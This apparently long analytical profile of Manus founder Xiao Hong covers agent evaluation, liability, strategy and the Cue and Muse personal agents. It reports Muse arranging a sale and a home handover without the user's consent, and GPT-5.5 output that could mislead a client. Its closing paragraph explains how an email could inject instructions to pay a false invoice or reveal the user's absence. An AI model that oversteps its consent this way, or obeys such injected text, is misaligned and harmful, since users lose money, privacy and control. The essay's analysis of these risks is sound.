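The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the index did not fall as projects took humans longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. If this holds more widely, agents will free some workers of most of their tasks and others of very few, so the shorter hours Xiao hopes for will be unevenly spread.

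Judging an agent's work is also harder for the user than the product makes it look. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture could have been fooled. Handing the judging to another agent doesn't yet solve this. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

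### Who answers for a mistake

If an agent makes a costly error, the blame could fall on the user, Manus or the companies that trained the models. In the ChinaTalk discussion, the policy writer Dean Ball expected American courts to struggle with such cases, partly because an American could hardly sue a Chinese company without going to court in Beijing. But he thought that leaving nobody liable would be a moral failing. He preferred contracts that assign responsibility in advance, perhaps with AI systems negotiating them and resolving disputes, though he said the models of the time weren't good enough for this. Wang objected that someone would still have to litigate the contracts.

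Krishnan thought it was too early to restrict agents that people were still testing on train bookings. He agreed that liability would matter once companies relied on them, and gave the example of an employee at the internet company Cloudflare who uses Manus to fix a bug and causes an outage.

Ball's proposal works best when everyone affected has signed a contract. A recruiter can agree terms with Manus, but a job applicant whose résumé the agent misreads has no contract with Manus, so contracts alone would leave the applicant without a remedy. Since the discussion, the company has moved to Singapore, and its business plan now includes audit logs, which should help establish who asked for what. A confirmed plan could also help show whether the error lay in the instructions or in the agent's work. The company leaves at least some of the final checking to the user. In its August 2026 post about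 generating speech, for instance, it tells users to review all AI-generated audio before publishing it.

Xiao's views on safety are hard to establish. Krishnan said in March 2025 that he had looked for comments by Xiao on the subject and found none, but he searched within days of the launch, and a lack of public comment doesn't show what Xiao thought. Ball said the product had no guardrails, although he had used it only briefly and had not checked the company's website thoroughly. In the interviews ChinaTalk translated, Xiao discusses users' private data, but as something that would set his company apart from competitors. He comes closest to discussing job losses in the "detour" passage, where he predicts shorter hours and doesn't mention unemployment.

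## How have his views changed as AI models improved?

Xiao was slow to believe in large language models, even though the company he founded in 2022 came to depend on them. In the January 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said he had "remained cautious" during the excitement over GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He described what came next mostly in terms of investors and users. In February 2023, he talked to an investor in large models who would not discuss products, however he asked. In March, he said, valuations fell, and people began to think that a start-up needed either a technical breakthrough or an application that did one contained job.

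Poe had neither, but that spring it was growing faster than any other AI product except ChatGPT. Xiao's team decided to stop resisting the demand for such a shell, and in the first half of 2023 it put all the major models into Monica. He changed his mind because Poe was growing, and he didn't claim to have foreseen what models would become.

He then kept to the new view when he could have sold the company. Early in 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to buy Monica for $30 million and absorb its team into the Doubao AI business. Xiao refused, and a funding round at the end of the year valued the company at nearly $100 million.

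He also said that the private data and context Monica's extension collected in the user's browser would set the company apart and protect its shell from imitators. The first version of Manus had much less of this information, since it worked on a cloud machine that started without the user's files or accounts.

### Building for the next model

By the time of his interview with Zhang Xiaojun in March 2025, Xiao had a theory, the new Andy–Bill law, of why a shell could last. An office worker who can't program has little direct use for a model that writes better code, but a product can make it useful by running the code out of sight and returning a chart. If the law is right, each improvement in models creates more of this work for application companies, so they gain from their suppliers' progress. Xiao therefore advised people not to set model companies and application companies against each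 other.

The law also explains his advice that founders guess which ability models will gain next, build for it and wait. A company whose product is ready when the ability arrives is months ahead of one that only then starts building. According to 立委, Xiao used this strategy successfully in his first start-up. But his company has also guessed wrong. It abandoned its browser, which relied on small models that could run on a laptop but weren't good enough.

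How long a founder has to wait depends on how fast models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that their time horizons double within months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, when Manus launched, so a founder building for four-hour tasks at that point had to wait for two doublings.

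These figures are only a rough guide to Manus's work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and someone still has to check everything a product does if it succeeds half the time. Even so, Xiao was right to bet that much stronger models would arrive soon.

In the interview, Xiao also discussed the view that large companies will win everything. He expected ByteDance and others to catch up quickly in agents, but he thought people who drew pessimistic conclusions from this were reasoning badly. As an example, he gave the argument that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had the best algorithm engineers, so it would be good at recommending content. That argument left out ByteDance, which was a newcomer when it built its business on recommendations. Xiao thought it was better to use game theory, by which he meant that a new player can change what all the others do. A forecast that considers only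 the existing players will miss this. 立委 adds DeepSeek, the Chinese model company, and Manus as examples.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the outcome is settled. But it gives no reason to expect any particular newcomer to succeed, and most start-ups don't change how their rivals compete. The same argument also applies against Manus once it is the established product, because the next entrant may be one of its own suppliers.

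### When suppliers became rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A day later, Zhang Tao spoke on stage just after the audience had seen the new product in a head-to-head comparison, and he estimated Manus's lead at about three months. Data Phoenix's *Manus vs OpenAI* transcribes the conversation.

OpenAI now also has a coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic has an agent for office work, Claude Cowork. The columnist Hayward writes in 钛媒体's *刚和扎克伯格“分手”，Manus就成了Meta的大麻烦* that nearly all of Manus's partners have become its competitors, and that what was new in Manus in 2025 is now standard. Hayward wonders why people whose usual AI service already does the job would install another product and pay for a second subscription.

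Xiao's comparison with Intel and Microsoft is weakest here. Intel sold chips and largely left word processors and spreadsheets to other companies, so it gained when more demanding software made people buy faster computers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell both models and products built on them. They earn money when Manus uses their models, but they would probably rather serve Manus's customers themselves.

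So far, many customers have been willing to pay for Manus anyway. In December 2025, the company said its sales were running at $125 million a year. Sacra estimates that the equivalent figure rose from $127 million at the end of that year to $450 million in June 2026. Such rapid growth would be unlikely if the suppliers' agents had made Manus redundant. However, Meta owned Manus for much of that time, which may have brought in business, and revenue doesn't show how much Manus paid to the model companies.

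A supplier can also stop selling its models. Cursor, the programming editor whose users gave Ji the idea for Manus, relied heavily on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its early days. When those companies released their own agents, Cursor put more effort into training its own models. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026. In *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026) presented the combination as a bet on the team that improves its product fastest. According to Hayward, OpenAI responded to the purchase by announcing that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November.

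If that account is right, the trigger was more Cursor's new owner, which has an AI laboratory, than Cursor's own product. An independent Manus should be less exposed to this risk than it was as part of Meta, but it isn't completely safe, since Tencent, one of the investors that bought it back, also trains models. Using several suppliers would reduce the harm from losing one, but a task that depends on the best model for code or images might still suffer.

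Unlike Cursor, Xiao's company has not started training models. In January 2024 he said he would consider it only if his business were much larger. By Sacra's estimate it now is, but Manus 2.0 still selects from other companies' models, including Claude and GPT, and Cascade, the technology the company developed for it, is an agent framework.

### From a temporary computer to a permanent one

Manus first gave its agent a temporary sandbox for each task. In March 2026, My Computer let the agent work on the user's own machine as well. On 30 April, Manus introduced Cloud Computer, a dedicated, always-on machine in a data centre that the customer pays for separately.

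A temporary machine is enough for a job that ends, such as ranking a folder of résumés, but a multiplayer game needs a server that players can reach at any hour. The company promoted hosting such games as one use of Manus 2.0 in September, along with automation. Manus could previously start a task at a set time. According to 华尔街见闻's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出 Personal Agent 应用 Cue*, an event can now start one too, such as a new email or a change in advertising figures. The user describes once what to watch for and how to respond. In 2025 a user handed over a task and left, but now the agent can begin work on a day when the user hasn't asked for anything.

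The same release extended the agent's access to the user's computer. Someone in a taxi can tell Manus by phone to find a presentation on the computer at home, turn it into a PDF and send it. The agent works in a separate, visible workspace and uses only the files, browsers and applications the user has approved.

Cue, a separate application released alongside Manus 2.0, gives each agent its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. An agent can answer a call for the user and leave a summary, or make payments within a budget the user sets. At a restaurant, the user can scan a code and have the agent order food or join the queue. Cue is still in early access, by invitation only.

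Most of these are changes in the product more than in Xiao's thinking. He had argued in 2025 that an agent has to interact with an environment and learn from the result, and each release gave the agent more of an environment to work in. My Computer is the exception, because the sandbox had been partly meant to keep the agent off the user's machine.

### What Xiao wrote in September 2026

Xiao explained the new products on 29 September in a long post on Jike, a Chinese social network. 凤凰网's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026) quotes his remark that products like Codex and Claude Cowork did not exist when his team made Manus. The remark is fair if he meant those products in their present form, although OpenAI had released Operator and Deep Research by the time Manus launched.

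He also wrote that Manus had always been a general agent, and compared the company to a business that sells computers. People may buy a computer mainly for work, he said, but one that couldn't play videos or games would be rather boring. The comparison helps explain why Manus Studio has a video editor and a game editor, a year after Zhang Tao said the company was concentrating on research, documents and slides. It is less helpful in that a computer can do so many things largely because other companies write software for it, whereas Manus built these two editors itself.

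The company's marketing has been less consistent than Xiao suggests. 字母榜's *Manus这次，直接冲着“人”去了* (2026) points out that Manus called its product a personal AI in a November 2025 announcement with Microsoft, and "your personal agent" when it connected the product to Telegram in February 2026. An agent can be both general and personal, since "general" describes the range of tasks and "personal" describes whom the agent serves. But a personal agent has to remember its user over months, and the first Manus was mainly for completing separate tasks.

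Huxiu's *Manus续了一命* (2026) draws on the post and the company's product material to describe what Xiao expects next. He thinks each agent will have its own computer, and that a single agent may later direct a computing cluster, a group of machines working together. Manus already does something similar on a small scale when Wide Research divides a job among several agents. A cluster would suit work that splits into many independent parts, but it would add little to a task in which each step depends on the one before, and it would cost far more.

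In the post, Xiao wrote that a "thing" with its own phone number, email address, means of payment and computer, and with enough "intelligence", might be called a "person" (the quotation marks are his). He then asked what would follow if it really were a person, and suggested that the shell on top should change a great deal, perhaps to include a group chat with many people and bots.

He was mainly thinking about product design, and he doesn't claim in the passage that agents are conscious or have rights. He had already called an agent "more like a human being" than a chatbot in 2025, and said that watching one use YouTube felt like creating a life. In 2025 he based the comparison on how the agent worked, by acting and responding to the result, whereas in 2026 he based it on what the agent has. The things on his list are practical, because businesses ask for a phone number, an email address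 and payment when someone makes a booking. But a small company also has all of these and a computer, and it isn't a human being. The definition therefore depends mostly on "enough intelligence", and Xiao doesn't specify how much that is.

He also called Poe a "shell" when he explained his change of mind. In 2023 he wanted a shell that gave one person access to many models, and now he wants one in which people and agents can work together. He still sees his business as designing what goes around the model.

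Cue's group chats fit less well with what Ji has said. In the company's example, a user planning a launch event in New York has one agent research venues, a second turn the results into a shortlist, and a third draft a presentation. This is close to the human division of labour, which Ji said in October 2025 that agents had no need to copy. Keeping agents separate may still be useful because each can have its own contacts and budget, but one capable agent could surely do all three steps here. 字母榜 notes that the user also has to assign the work, and may not want to manage a team of AI agents.

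Xiao has clearly changed course on the Chinese market. In an earlier interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said he had chosen to sell to consumers overseas because that market was larger and more commercially viable, while the domestic one seemed harder. In the 2026 post he said a version for China was being prepared, and the company is building a team for it and working with Chinese model makers. He may have been responding to events as much as changing his opinion. China had blocked the sale to Meta, and Huxiu cites a Caixin report that Tencent, ZhenFund, Sequoia China and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for about $2 billion. In 2025 Xiao had said he could only treat geopolitics as "an input".

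### Muse, and an agent with its own wallet

Meta released a personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, 20 days before Cue. According to 字母榜, people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in less than three weeks. Muse also has its own computer in the cloud, with a browser, and can handle email, book travel and shop while the user is away. Meta says it built Muse from the ground up. Development began in early 2026, when Manus was part of Meta, but Huxiu found no public evidence that Muse uses Manus's code or models.

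The main difference is whose name the agent acts in. With permission, Muse works through accounts the user already has, such as email, Instagram or Facebook, and it remembers the user's habits and relationships. A Cue agent can write from its own address and pay from its own wallet. A restaurant might therefore get a booking request from the user's account if Muse sent it, but from an unfamiliar assistant if a Cue agent did. The contrast isn't absolute, because Manus can also connect to a user's Gmail and other services.

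Meta's approach suits a company that already runs WhatsApp and Instagram and is putting Muse into its AI glasses. Manus has nothing comparable, so it has more reason to get people to sign up for the agent itself. It has also looked for a partner with more reach, and in October 2026 announced an arrangement with the phone maker OPPO.

A separate identity makes a Cue agent safer. If the agent has only its own mailbox and a wallet with a small budget, a mistake exposes less than it would in an account that holds years of the user's messages. But this advantage shrinks each time the user connects a personal account to make the agent more useful.

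A budget also controls only one kind of mistake. Hayward describes a complaint on X from a technology video creator who said that Muse had tried to sell a second-hand keyboard at a steep discount and had arranged a handover at the creator's home without consent. This is one user's account, and it is unclear what permissions the creator had given Muse. If it is accurate, a spending limit would not have helped, because Muse was selling. Muse would have needed to ask the creator before agreeing to a price or telling a stranger when to come.

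An agent with a public address is also open to attack. In the loop Xiao described in 2025, anything the environment returns is added to the model's next prompt. Anyone who learns a Cue agent's email address can therefore send it text that the model will read, including an instruction to pay a false invoice or reveal when the user is away. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The budget would limit how much money the agent could lose, but it would not stop the agent from revealing when the user is away.
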